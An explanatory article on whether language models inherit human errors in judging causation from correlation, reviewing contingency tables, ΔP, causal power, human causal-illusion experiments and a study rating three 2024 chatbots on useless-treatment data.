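# Do language models inherit human errors in judging causation from correlation?

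## Correlation, causation and what inheriting an error would mean

Judging causation from correlation means deciding, from a record of which events occurred together, whether one produces the other. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the 1960s, often using a made-up medicine and made-up patients. They have repeatedly found that many people conclude the medicine works when it makes no difference, especially if many patients took it and got better. In *Illusions of causality*, a review of their group's experiments over twenty years, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) link this mistake to the appeal of homeopathy, which 34% of Europeans believed in although it does no better than a placebo.

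Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people. It would not be surprising if they had also picked up human mistakes in judging causation from correlation. Users now ask them about medicines, diets and policies, where a good answer often depends on this judgement. People make two different mistakes of this kind, and a model can also be wrong in ways that people are not.

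### The contingency table

Suppose 150 people catch the same illness. A hundred take a drug, fifty do not, and some in each group recover. A contingency table sorts them into four cells.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | a = 80 | b = 20 |
| Did not take the drug | c = 40 | d = 10 |

Cell a contains the cases where the cause and the outcome are both present, which here are the eighty patients who took the drug and recovered. It holds more than half of all the patients and twice as many as cell c. Someone who remembers mainly those eighty recoveries will think the drug works.

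The comparison that counts is between rates. Psychologists usually measure it with ΔP ("delta P"), the outcome's rate with the cause minus its rate without it:

ΔP = a/(a+b) − c/(c+d) = 80/100 − 40/50 = 0.80 − 0.80 = 0

Four in five patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. Cell a is twice the size of cell c only because twice as many people took the drug as did not. If only 20 of the 50 untreated patients had recovered, ΔP would have been 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, which would suggest that the drug helps. A negative ΔP would suggest that it hinders recovery. When ΔP is zero, as in the table, the data show a null contingency, and a person who concludes from such data that the drug works has a causal illusion.

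People are generally decent at judging causation from correlation. Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* that when a drug really does help or harm, people's ratings follow ΔP fairly well in both direction and strength. People consistently have trouble when ΔP is zero, meaning the outcome is equally likely with or without the drug.

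### Two errors that look alike

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines two variables as correlated if knowing one changes the probability of the other, and independent if it does not. In the table above, 120 of the 150 patients recovered, which is 80%. The recovery rate among patients who took the drug is also 80%. Taking the drug and recovering are therefore independent, and anyone who credits the drug is perceiving a correlation that does not exist.

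The textbook warning that correlation does not imply causation concerns a different error, in which the correlation is real but the reader misinterprets it. Suppose another drug does nothing, and 90% of patients with a mild form of the illness recover, compared with 40% of those with a severe form. Patients with the mild form are well enough to get to the clinic, so they receive most of the drug.

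| | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Severe illness | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All patients | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Among all patients ΔP is 0.30, and treated patients really did recover more often. But within each form of the illness the drug makes no difference, and the whole gap comes from who got treated. Severity here is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause (treatment) and the outcome (recovery).

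*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a survey that joins the two fields, explains the notation causal theorists use for what went wrong here. P(recovery | drug) is the recovery rate among people who took the drug, 80% in this example. P(recovery | do(drug)) is the recovery rate if someone intervened to give everybody the drug. With 100 mild and 100 severe cases, that would be 90 + 40 recoveries out of 200, or 65%, and the rate would also be 65% if the drug were withheld from everybody. The "do" operation removes the influence of whatever normally determines the supposed cause. A randomised trial does the same thing physically. In the encyclopedia's example, a coin flip determines who takes a drug for high blood pressure, so education and health insurance can no longer affect who takes it, as they ordinarily do.

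To avoid the illusion in the first table, a reasoner has to do some arithmetic and take the untreated people into account. Avoiding the error in the second table requires asking how the patients came to be treated or not, which the four counts don't show. A reasoner might be very good at one of these tasks and very bad at the other, so a language model's score on a test of one is weak evidence of its ability at the other.

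### Chain, common cause and collider

With three variables there are three basic ways for causes to line up, and each leaves its own trace in the correlations.

In a chain, one thing causes a second, which causes a third. For example, a drug lowers blood pressure, and lower blood pressure prevents strokes. All three pairs are correlated, including the drug and strokes, but the correlation between the drug and strokes disappears when we hold blood pressure, the middle variable, fixed. Among patients with the same blood pressure, knowing who took the drug does not help predict who will have a stroke, provided that the drug affects strokes only through blood pressure.

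In a common cause structure, one thing causes two others. In the second table, for example, severity affects both treatment and recovery. Again, all three pairs are correlated, and the correlation between the two effects disappears when we hold the common cause fixed, as it did when the table separated mild from severe cases.

A collider is a variable that is the common effect of two causes. Each cause is correlated with the effect, but the causes are not correlated with each other until one looks only at cases with a given value of the effect. Ambuehl and colleagues use the example of a university that admits students either for their ability or for their parents' donations. If half of all applicants are able, half have rich parents, the two traits are unrelated, and either is enough to get in, then three quarters of applicants are admitted, and two thirds of those admitted are able. Among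 admitted students with rich parents, only half are able, while all those without rich parents are. Wealth and ability are therefore negatively correlated among admitted students, even though they are unrelated among applicants. Knowing that a student had one sufficient reason for admission makes the other less probable, an inference psychologists call "explaining away".

The chain and the common cause produce the same pattern of correlations, so they can't be distinguished using observational data alone, however much there is. The collider produces a different pattern. "Correlation does not imply causation" is therefore true of a single pair of variables but slightly too strong for three, where the correlations rule out some causal structures but not others.

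### Making and questioning a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model a vast collection of text and adjust the strengths of its internal connections so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not yet trained to respond in any particular way. Post-training, which prepares the model for use, includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward may depend on what human raters prefer or, in areas such as mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct.

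Human habits of thought could enter through the pretraining text, the examples or the raters' preferences. Rewards for correct answers should, if anything, weaken these habits. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, so a habit might pass from one model to another.

How one puts the question also matters, because a model can answer straight away or first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model that answered directly gave "sugar cube" and then made up reasons why that fitted. A model that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. With a contingency table, a chain of thought lets a model divide 80 by 100 and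 40 by 50 before it gives a number, so a test that doesn't allow such working measures something closer to a first impression.

### What inheritance would require

Current opinion on models and human biases is divided. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that on classic psychological tasks models reproduce the whole catalogue of human biases, frequently in exaggerated form. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on such tasks, though perhaps because they recognise the problems from their training data. Neither result would settle whether models inherit the human errors about causation. For that, one would have to show four things:

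1. The model makes an error against a standard that one can defend.
2. The error goes in the direction of the human error.
3. It carries the human signature, growing and shrinking as the human error does when the data vary.
4. It comes from the training data.

A wrong answer alone meets only the first condition, and an answer that looks wrong may not meet even that. Zero is the right rating for a null contingency only if the treated and untreated patients were alike to begin with. If doctors gave the drug to sicker patients, equal recovery rates would suggest that it helped. Some psychologists have argued for this reason that people who rate the drug above zero may be reasoning well from different assumptions.

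Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, tested that defence. Their 260 participants saw 48 patients, half of them treated, and three quarters of each half recovered. Some participants also watched a coin toss decide who got the drug. They rated its effectiveness at 54.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 52.5 among those who were not told about the coin toss. A second experiment explained the purpose of random assignment and let participants continue only if they had understood it, but it also found no reduction in the ratings. So missing information about who got the drug does not explain the human error. A test for models should still state how patients were chosen for treatment, because otherwise a model could lose marks for reasonably allowing that the treated patients were sicker.

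The sample size also leaves some uncertainty. With 100 treated and 50 untreated patients, as in the first table, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points either way. Zero is the best estimate, but a cautious reader could allow for a small effect. That caution could explain a rating of 5, but a rating of 60 would suggest an illusion.

The answer scale can also create part of an error. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, showed 119 people a light and an electric shock that were unrelated. The mean rating was 56.8 among people who answered on a scale from "no effect" to "definitely causes", and 39.3 among those whose scale also included "definitely prevents". People still saw a causal link on the second scale, but their mean rating was nearly a third lower, although both groups saw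 the same data.

One-sided scales cause a further problem for the second condition. If the correct answer is zero and the scale starts at zero, every error is an overestimate, so every error looks like the human one. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) brought the ineffective-medicine task to language models and counted any rating above zero as bias. They had no results from people on the same task to compare with, and they acknowledged that models may simply avoid the ends of a scale.

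When a task allows different kinds of wrong answer, models have given them. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve classic reasoning problems, ten times each, and scored every answer on whether it was correct and whether it was what a person would typically say. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error in 22% of its answers and errors not typical of humans, such as faulty logic or arithmetic, in 41%. The smallest version of Llama 2 did so in 17% and 61%, respectively. These models are long obsolete, and their error rates are no guide to those of current models, but scoring answers in both ways is still worthwhile.

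Matching the human pattern of errors is a more demanding test. People rate a useless drug more highly when recovery is common and when many patients take it, even though ΔP is zero in every case. A model that answered 50 to every table would overestimate the drug's effect without showing this pattern. Detecting the pattern requires tables that vary in how common recovery is and how many patients take the drug, so a single striking answer from a chatbot is weak evidence that it has inherited the human error.

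Colliders, in which two independent causes share an effect, allow a similar check. People explain away too little and tend to treat the two causes as if they went together. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) uses these two tendencies as a "bias signature" and finds that most models lack it. They explain away more strongly than people do and treat the causes as independent. A minority link the causes as people do.

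Even if a language model passed all of these tests, its resemblance to people could have a source other than inheritance. Chow and colleagues note that simple models of associative learning, which strengthen the link between two events according to how they occur together, predict both the causal illusion and its growth when the outcome is common. These models learn without any human text. People and language models might therefore develop the same error separately, because it is an easy one for anything that learns from co-occurrence. Carro and colleagues also suggest that text may not carry much of the bias, since people form these illusions mostly through direct experience.

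To trace an error to training data, researchers need to change the data and see whether the error changes. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this for post-training in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on both their own and each other's instruction data, then measured 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data. This suggests that pretraining is the main source of the biases, but the two base models differed in architecture as well as pretraining data. The researchers judged it too expensive to pretrain one model on different collections of text, and without that experiment, the biases can't be attributed specifically to human writing.

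## How people judge an ineffective medicine

Most of the evidence on how people judge an ineffective medicine comes from a single task, in which a participant plays a doctor testing a fictitious drug on a fictitious disease. Participants therefore have no prior knowledge of either, though they may still assume that medicines generally work.

### One patient at a time

In the version that Chow and colleagues used, participants see 40 patients one at a time. For each patient, they learn whether the patient got the drug, rate the patient's chances of recovery, and then find out whether the patient recovered. The prediction is mainly there to keep participants paying attention. After the last patient, they rate the drug. The screen never shows the four totals of the contingency table, so participants base this rating on their impression of the 40 cases.

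Some researchers leave out the predictions, some let participants choose which patients to treat, and some show the totals all at once. The final rating usually runs from 0 ("not effective at all") to 100 ("perfectly effective").

The resulting illusion can be widespread. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (García‐Arch, Rodríguez‐Ferreiro and Barberia, 2024) describes an experiment by Torres and colleagues with 48 cases. The outcome occurred in 27 of the 36 cases where the supposed cause was present and in 9 of the 12 where it was absent, a rate of 75% either way. Only 3% of participants gave a rating of zero, and 87% gave 50 or more.

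In that experiment, both the cause and the outcome were common. Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024) varied how common each was, one at a time, in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*. They showed 85 people four sets of 40 patients over two sessions at least three days apart, and asked for a rating after each set.

| | a | b | c | d | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
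| Recovery rare | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 18.6 |
| Recovery common | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 43.7 |
| Drug rare | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 31.3 |
| Drug common | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 43.5 |

ΔP is zero in every row. The mean rating rose by 25 points when the recovery rate went from 20% to 80%, with half of the patients treated in both cases. This increase, called the outcome-density effect, is large, at about 1.5 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's ratings typically differ from one another. The mean rating rose by 12 points, or about half a standard deviation, when the share of patients taking the drug went from 20% to 80%, with half of the patients recovering in both cases. This second increase is called the cause-density effect.

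Shankar and colleagues repeated each half of the experiment with nearly a hundred new people and got increases of 25 and 13 points. This time they sometimes revealed whether the patient had recovered before whether they had taken the drug. The order made little difference, so people's judgments seem to depend on which event is the supposed cause rather than which one they see first.

The cause-density effect is the less dependable of the two. In the original experiment, people who had already completed the session with rare and common recoveries showed no clear cause-density effect when they came back. Their ratings were 34.5 when the drug was rare and 40.2 when it was common, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

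Outside the laboratory, people largely control how often the cause occurs, because they decide when to take a medicine. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2015), in *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, let 64 psychology students choose which of 40 patients to treat with a medicine. Three quarters of patients recovered whether or not they took it. On average, the students treated 72% of patients, which left few untreated patients for comparison, and rated the medicine's effectiveness at 54.4.

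The same students also tested an effective drug. With it, 75% of patients recovered, and without it, 12.5% did, so ΔP was 0.625. They rated this drug 70.3, only 16 points above the useless one. Students with stronger paranormal beliefs rated the useless drug higher and gave it to more patients, but their ratings of the effective drug were similar to other students' ratings.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, used an experiment by Buehner and Cheng to measure how well people track differences in ΔP. Across the experiment's fifteen combinations of outcome rates, mean ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with ΔP. The correlation was 0.98 for a set of experiments by Lober and Shanks. But in Buehner and Cheng's data, the ratings at ΔP = 0 fell steadily as the outcome became rarer.

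Young children show the outcome-density effect too. In *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent*, Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2017) had children aged 6 to 8 judge a planting contest between two characters. Plants came up equally often whether or not a character had planted anything, but they came up often for one character and rarely for the other. The children saw a stronger link between planting and growing for the character who often got plants. People probably don't need to read much to acquire this error.

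### Counting some patients more than others

Researchers usually describe the error as giving unequal weight to the four cells of the table. McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007) review four decades of evidence for this in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*. Some researchers estimated the weights statistically from people's ratings. Others, including Kao and Wasserman, inferred them from the pattern of answers across many tables, and still others asked people directly which cells mattered. With all these methods, joint presence (cell a) counts most, joint absence (cell d) counts least, and b and c fall in between. Wasserman and colleagues found that even participants who said all four cells were equally important gave extra weight to joint presence in their ratings.

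Unequal weights are enough to produce both density effects. Suppose that a judge adds up the evidence for the drug, which is the patients in cells a and d, and subtracts the evidence against it, which is the patients in b and c:

score = (weight of a × a) − (weight of b × b) − (weight of c × c) + (weight of d × d)

If all the weights are 1, each of Shankar and colleagues' four tables scores zero. If the weights are instead 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which are made-up numbers in the order that Wasserman and colleagues reported, the table with common recovery scores 16 − 3.2 − 9.6 + 1.6 = 4.8, and the table with rare recovery scores −4.8. The table in which most patients take the drug scores 2.4, and the table in which few do scores −2.4.

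Making recovery common moves 12 treated patients from b to a, which raises the score by 1.8 each, and 12 untreated patients from d to c, which lowers it by 1.0 each, for a net gain of 12 × 0.8 = 9.6. Making the drug common moves 12 recovered patients from c to a, which raises the score by 1.6 each, and 12 unrecovered patients from d to b, which lowers it by 1.2 each, for a net gain of 12 × 0.4 = 4.8. The first gain, the outcome-density effect, is larger because b has more weight than c. With these weights it is twice the second, which is about the ratio in the human data.

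That match is weak evidence for the rule, since other weights would give other ratios. The rule also gives a higher score when recovery is common than when the drug is common, whereas people rated those two tables almost identically, at 43.7 and 43.5. The rule's four scores average zero, while the four human ratings average 34. Extra weight on joint presence would raise the average, as would a prior belief that medicines work.

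As Shankar and colleagues acknowledge, weights of this kind summarise people's judgements but don't show what produces them. The cause could be attention, memory, expectation or something else. Whether unequal weights are irrational depends on what people are trying to work out, and psychologists have proposed several possibilities that would make some of the apparent errors sensible.

### Causal power

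ΔP may be the wrong standard. The psychologist Cheng argued in 1997 that ΔP measures correlation, while people are trying to estimate causal power, the chance that the drug would cure a patient who would otherwise stay ill.

The formula takes only a few steps. Let q be the proportion of patients who recover without the drug, and let p be the drug's causal power. Assume that the drug never does harm and that it acts independently of whatever else makes people better. Among treated patients, a proportion q would have recovered anyway. The remaining 1 − q would not have, and the drug cures a proportion p of those. So the recovery rate among treated patients is q + (1 − q)p. Subtracting q, the rate among untreated patients, leaves ΔP = (1 − q)p, and therefore

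p = ΔP / (1 − q)

Griffiths and Tenenbaum illustrate the difference with two chemicals that may switch on genes in mice. In one experiment, 30 of 60 uninjected mice express the gene, compared with 36 of 60 injected mice. In the other, 54 of 60 uninjected mice express it, compared with all 60 injected mice. ΔP is 0.1 in both. But the first chemical worked on about six of the thirty mice it could have affected, a causal power of 0.2, while the second worked on all six, a causal power of 1. It therefore seems reasonable to judge the second chemical stronger, even though ΔP is the same.

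This is a good defence of some judgements about drugs that work. It does nothing for the causal illusion, because when ΔP is zero, causal power is zero as well, whether 20% or 80% of patients recover. (If everyone recovers without the drug, causal power is undefined, since nobody is left for the drug to cure.)

Misjudged rates may account for part of the illusion in some people. If someone thinks that ΔP is 0.05 when it is really zero, the formula gives a causal power of 0.06 when 20% of untreated patients recover and 0.25 when 80% do, so small errors could look like an outcome-density effect. In some experiments, participants do estimate a higher rate of the outcome with the cause than without it. But such errors do not explain why ratings rise when the drug is common, and people's own estimates of the rates don't always show them. In *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*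 (Blanco and Matute, 2019), participants tested whether a useless spray caused a mutation in alien eggs. One group of 29 estimated that 60 in 100 eggs would mutate without the spray and 52 in 100 with it, but still rated the spray's effectiveness at 50.6 out of 100.

### Rare events and common ones

McKenzie and Mikkelsen defend the weights people give the four cells. In their view, people are using the cases in front of them to infer whether two things are related in general, not just summarising those cases, and for that purpose some cells are more informative than others.

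Their example has two properties, each present in 10% of cases. If the properties are unrelated, both will be present in 1% of cases and both absent in 81%. If they have a moderate correlation of 0.5, both will be present in 5.5% of cases and both absent in 85.5%. A case with both properties is 5.5 times as likely if the properties are related, which is strong evidence that they are. A case with neither is only 1.06 times as likely, which is almost no evidence. A case with just one is half as likely if the properties are related, so the strength of its evidence falls in between. People rank the importance of the cells in the same order.

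More generally, joint presence is more informative than joint absence whenever the two properties' frequencies add up to less than 100%. McKenzie and Mikkelsen think this is usually the case, because people tend to have words for the rarer side of a distinction. For example, most things are not red, and most people do not have a fever.

McKenzie and Mikkelsen tested whether people change which cell they treat as better evidence when absence is the rare state. Some of their 306 students looked for a link between high-school pupils' emotional health and dropping out, knowing that few pupils are disturbed and few drop out. When the records listed "emotionally disturbed" and "dropped out", nearly all chose the yes/yes pupil as the better evidence of a link. When the records listed "emotionally healthy" and "graduated", most chose the no/no pupil, who was the same disturbed dropout. Students who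 judged unfamiliar genotypes and personality types preferred yes/yes, whatever the labels stood for.

Giving more weight to joint presence makes sense when the cause and the outcome are rare, but typical experiments on causal illusions make both common, and the same reasoning then gives more weight to joint absence. In Torres and colleagues' data, each was present 75% of the time. At those frequencies, and with the same correlation of 0.5 as the alternative, a case of joint presence is only 1.17 times as likely if there is a link, while a case of joint absence is 2.5 times as likely. Multiplying the ratios for all 48 cases gives odds of about 260 to 1 in favour of no link. A judge who kept using the ratios for rare events would conclude with great confidence that there is a link, because each of the 27 cases of joint presence would count as 5.5 to 1 in favour. The rarity argument explains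 where the habit could have come from, but it doesn't justify the habit in data that plainly show both events to be common.

People do adjust the habit to some extent. Before Blanco and Matute's participants tested the spray, some of them saw 20 untreated eggs, of which 14 mutated, which led them to expect mutations to be common. They then rated the useless spray at 33.1 on average, against 50.6 for people without this training, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Their average rating was still well above zero. In a second experiment with 130 people, mutations were rare, and training people to expect this raised the mean rating from 23.9 to 32.2. The rarity argument predicts the direction of both shifts. Blanco and Matute also asked participants directly which kinds of case counted as evidence and which as coincidence, but the answers were too noisy to show whether the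 weights had changed.

### Whether there is any effect at all

Scientists distinguish between how strong an effect is and whether it exists, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum start from this distinction. ΔP and causal power both measure strength. If people think they are being asked whether an effect exists, their ratings might make more sense.

Causal support compares two explanations of the data. In the first, only background causes produce recoveries, while in the second the drug produces some as well. The strengths of these causes are unspecified, so one averages the probability of the data under each explanation over every strength from 0 to 1. Causal support is the logarithm of the ratio of the second average to the first. It is positive when the data favour the drug having an effect and negative when they favour it having none.

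When eight patients take a drug and ΔP is zero, the strength of the evidence against the drug depends on how many would have recovered without it. If none would have, the drug had eight chances to show an effect and failed each time, which is fairly good evidence that it does nothing. If six would have recovered anyway, it had only about two chances, and two failures are weak evidence. If all eight would have recovered, the data can't count against the drug at all. A careful judge should therefore be less ready to dismiss a useless drug when recovery is common, so the outcome-density effect would arise even if nobody made an error.

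This fits the data better than its rivals. Across Buehner and Cheng's fifteen combinations, its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, compared with 0.89 for ΔP and 0.88 for causal power. But correlations only measure whether predictions and ratings rise and fall together. They would be the same if every rating were 30 points too high, so the result doesn't show whether people should rate useless drugs so highly.

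The dual-factor rule, due to Hattori and Oaksford, is a shortcut rather than a full calculation. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, gives the formula:

H = a / √((a + b)(a + c))

H is the square root of the product of two proportions, the share of treated patients who recovered and the share of recovered patients who had been treated. It leaves out cell d, the patients who were neither treated nor recovered. A standard correlation coefficient approaches H as the number of cases in cell d grows without limit. This is roughly the situation when someone wonders whether a certain food causes a rash, since there are countless occasions with neither food nor rash. When two events are unrelated, their correlation is 0. H is close to that, at 0.01, if each event happens 1% of the time, but it rises to 0.75 if each happens 75% of the time.

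The three proposals yield quite different results for Shankar and colleagues' tables. The "chance of a link" below comes from Griffiths and Tenenbaum's method, with even starting odds that the drug has any effect.

| | Mean human rating | Causal power | Chance of a link | Dual-factor rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rare | 18.6 | 0 | 16% | 0.32 |
| Recovery common | 43.7 | 0 | 38% | 0.63 |
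| Drug rare | 31.3 | 0 | 30% | 0.32 |
| Drug common | 43.5 | 0 | 28% | 0.63 |

The chance of a link is close to the human ratings in the top three rows. Some of this match must be luck, since the chances depend on starting from even odds, and participants rated how effective the drug was, not how likely it was to have any effect. Still, the match suggests that a good part of the outcome-density effect could be reasonable. Causal support does not justify the cause-density effect, because in the bottom row, giving the drug to more patients slightly lowers the chance of a link, from 30% to 28%, while people's ratings rise by 12 points.

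The dual-factor rule produces a cause-density effect, but it makes this effect the same size as the outcome-density effect because it treats cells b and c alike. In people, the outcome-density effect is about twice as large as the cause-density effect.

Researchers have not agreed on which model best describes human judgement. Hattori and Oaksford compared 41 models and found that their own did best. Perales and Shanks pooled data from many experiments and favoured a rule that weighs confirming cases against disconfirming ones, much like the weighted score above. According to *A long argument for a short rule*, a psychology dissertation, a version of ΔP with weighted cells does best on Perales and Shanks's own comparison and can be derived as an estimate of causal power. The leading models all depart from plain ΔP. A model can fit people's answers very well even if those answers are wrong,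 so these comparisons can't show whether the illusion is an error.

The amount of data is a better test, because someone who is reasonably unsure about a drug after 48 patients should be less unsure after 288. For data like those of Torres and colleagues, and again starting from even odds, the chance of a link falls from 36% after 48 cases to about 21% after 288. García‐Arch and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people saw 288 patients in six blocks of 48 and rated the drug after each block. About 41% of participants gave lower and lower ratings. The other 59% started with higher ratings and did not change them. A separate group gave only one rating, after all 288 patients, and it was about as high as the others' ratings after the first 48. It is hard to see how a majority who learn nothing from 240 more patients could be following any of the rational accounts.

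### Thirteen of sixteen

A nonzero rating can still be acceptable, because a small sample cannot rule out a small effect. If 16 patients take a drug and 16 do not, and 13 recover in each group, the drug may still have a small effect, and one can calculate how large it could be.

If every recovery rate was equally likely beforehand (a "uniform prior") and 13 of 16 people in a group recover, the best estimate of the group's true recovery rate is 14/18, or 78%, with a standard deviation of 0.095. The difference between the true rates of two such groups has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √2 × 0.095, or about 0.135. So a true difference of 10 percentage points in either direction would not be surprising.

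A judge who is sure the drug does no harm can rule out the negative half of the possible differences. The average of the positive half is about 0.8 × 0.135, or 0.11, so this judge should expect the drug to raise the recovery rate by about 11 percentage points, even though the same number of patients recovered in both groups. It would be wrong to mark the judge down for answering 11 instead of 0.

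The answer could be even higher if the judge takes the scale to mean causal power, because 11 points is a large share of the roughly 22% who would otherwise stay ill. A judge who is certain that the drug has some effect, and initially considers every causal power from 0 to 1 equally likely, should expect it to cure about 34% of those patients. A judge who starts with even odds that the drug does nothing should expect about 14%.

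These allowances shrink as the data grow. With 130 of 160 patients recovering in each group, the judge who rules out harm should expect a benefit of 3 to 4 points. The allowances are also too small to explain the ratings people give. For Torres and colleagues' 48 cases, even a judge who is certain there is a link and reads the scale as causal power should answer about 28, but nearly nine in ten participants gave 50 or more.

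### Teaching people to compare

The illusion comes largely from neglecting the untreated patients, so in four experiments Chow and colleagues tried to reduce it by reminding people about them. Some participants read a page on why clinical trials leave some patients untreated, and what it means if the two groups recover at the same rate. Others also worked through three short stories about drug companies' claims and learned after each one whether the evidence supported the claim.

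The table shows how many standard deviations the average rating was above zero when 80% of patients recovered. The scale ran from −100 ("effectively worsens the disease") to 100.

| | Ordinary instructions | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Participants choose whom to treat; one page | 1.16 | 0.91 |
| Participants choose whom to treat; page and stories | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Treatment fixed in advance; page and stories | 1.16 | 0.91 |
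| Totals shown on one screen; page and stories | 0.66 | 0.45 |

The lesson reduced the illusion a little in every experiment but never eliminated it, and some of the individual comparisons were statistically weak. When Chow and colleagues combined the two experiments in which participants chose whom to treat, the lesson lowered ratings by 7 points on the 200-point scale. About half of this drop came from participants giving the drug to fewer patients and so seeing more untreated ones. The rest was too small to distinguish from chance. The lesson may therefore have improved the evidence people collected more than the way they interpreted it.

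The page and stories worked more directly when people saw the totals instead of one patient after another. They lowered ratings by 11 points, with no sign that this came from treating fewer patients. The illusion was also weaker to begin with, perhaps because people could compare the two groups without relying on memory. But participants who saw 80% of patients recover still rated the drug above zero on average, even though they had all four numbers in front of them and had just been taught how to use them.

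Asking people to estimate recovery rates with and without the drug may also help. In the experiment with 288 patients, the people who rated the drug after every block also estimated how many of 100 new patients would recover with it and how many without it. Only this group's ratings fell. The researchers suggest that participants learned from these questions that both rates matter. However, this group also gave six ratings instead of one, so either the questions or the repeated ratings could explain the fall.

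Preventing a causal illusion is probably easier than removing one. Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019), in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, describe a study by Yarritu and colleagues in which some participants first came to believe in a useless treatment. Those participants later had trouble noticing that an effective treatment worked.

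## Language models given the ineffective-medicine test

People form the illusion after seeing a few dozen patients one at a time. Carro and colleagues gave three language models the same kind of evidence as a written list and asked the same question at the end. All three rated useless treatments at 50 out of 100 or higher at least half the time. The researchers had expected the models to do well, because they had the whole list in their input and didn't have to rely on memory.

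### A thousand lists of patients

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of a treatment and a condition, of four kinds. Some had made-up names, such as the medicine Glimber for Drizzlemorn disorder. Some had only letters, such as treatment A for illness B. The rest used either alternative treatments, such as acupuncture for back pain, or established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever. An algorithm generated ten lists for each pair, 1,000 in all. Each list had 20 to 100 patients and showed whether each patient took the treatment and whether they recovered. ΔP was meant to be zero in every list.

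In most prompts, the model had to imagine being a doctor and then rate the treatment from 0 to 100. The wording came from *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*, a 2021 study of people by Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024 and long obsolete. Each model rated every list ten times at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model nearly always picks the most probable word. The last row of the table shows results that Carro and colleagues had reported in December 2024, from a single run at the models' default temperatures.

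| | GPT-4o-Mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 75.7 | 40.5 | 33.1 |
| Median rating | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 11.4 | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| Zeros, ten runs | 0% | 4.6% | 20.5% |
| Zeros, single run | 0% | 12.1% | 28.5% |

The two rows of zeros probably count different things. For the ten runs, the researchers seem to have averaged each list's ten ratings before testing them, because Gemini's median is 45 in the text but 50 in the table of individual ratings. An average is zero only if all ten ratings are zero, so if they did average the ratings, Gemini answered zero all ten times for about a fifth of the lists. A model that answered zero at random 28.5% of the time would almost never do so ten times in a row. Something about those lists therefore led Gemini to the right answer, although the researchers suggest that its zeros may just reflect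 its variability.

The kind of treatment made little difference. Ratings for invented and unnamed treatments were, if anything, slightly higher than those for the others. In the 2024 report, Gemini's ratings varied most between the four kinds, while those of the other two models hardly changed. Paracetamol for fever did not stand out, as it should have if the models had been drawing on what they knew about medicine.

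Carro and colleagues conclude that the models have not reliably learned contingency as a principle of causal judgement. They also think the results support the view that language models repeat causal language without understanding it. The ratings alone are not enough evidence for this, because a model could arrive at the same ratings in several ways.

### Zero or fifty

Claude's average was about 40, but it nearly always answered either 0 or something close to 50. In the single run, its mean was 43.5 and 12.1% of its answers were zeros, so its other answers averaged 43.5/0.879, or about 49. Its standard deviation in that run was 16.8. The split between the zeros and the rest accounts for nearly all of this, so the nonzero answers had a standard deviation of only about 5. Gemini's nonzero answers averaged 47, with a wider spread of about 13.

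An answer of 50 is hard to interpret. An unsure model might choose it because it is the middle of the scale and the prompt offered no way to say that the data did not settle the matter. A model that avoids the ends of a scale would also tend to choose 50. But the prompt defined 50 as "quite effective", so anyone taking the labels literally would read it as an endorsement. Readers may also take "quite effective" to mean either fairly or very effective. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, an experiment with high school students, used the clearer label "moderately effective" for the same point.

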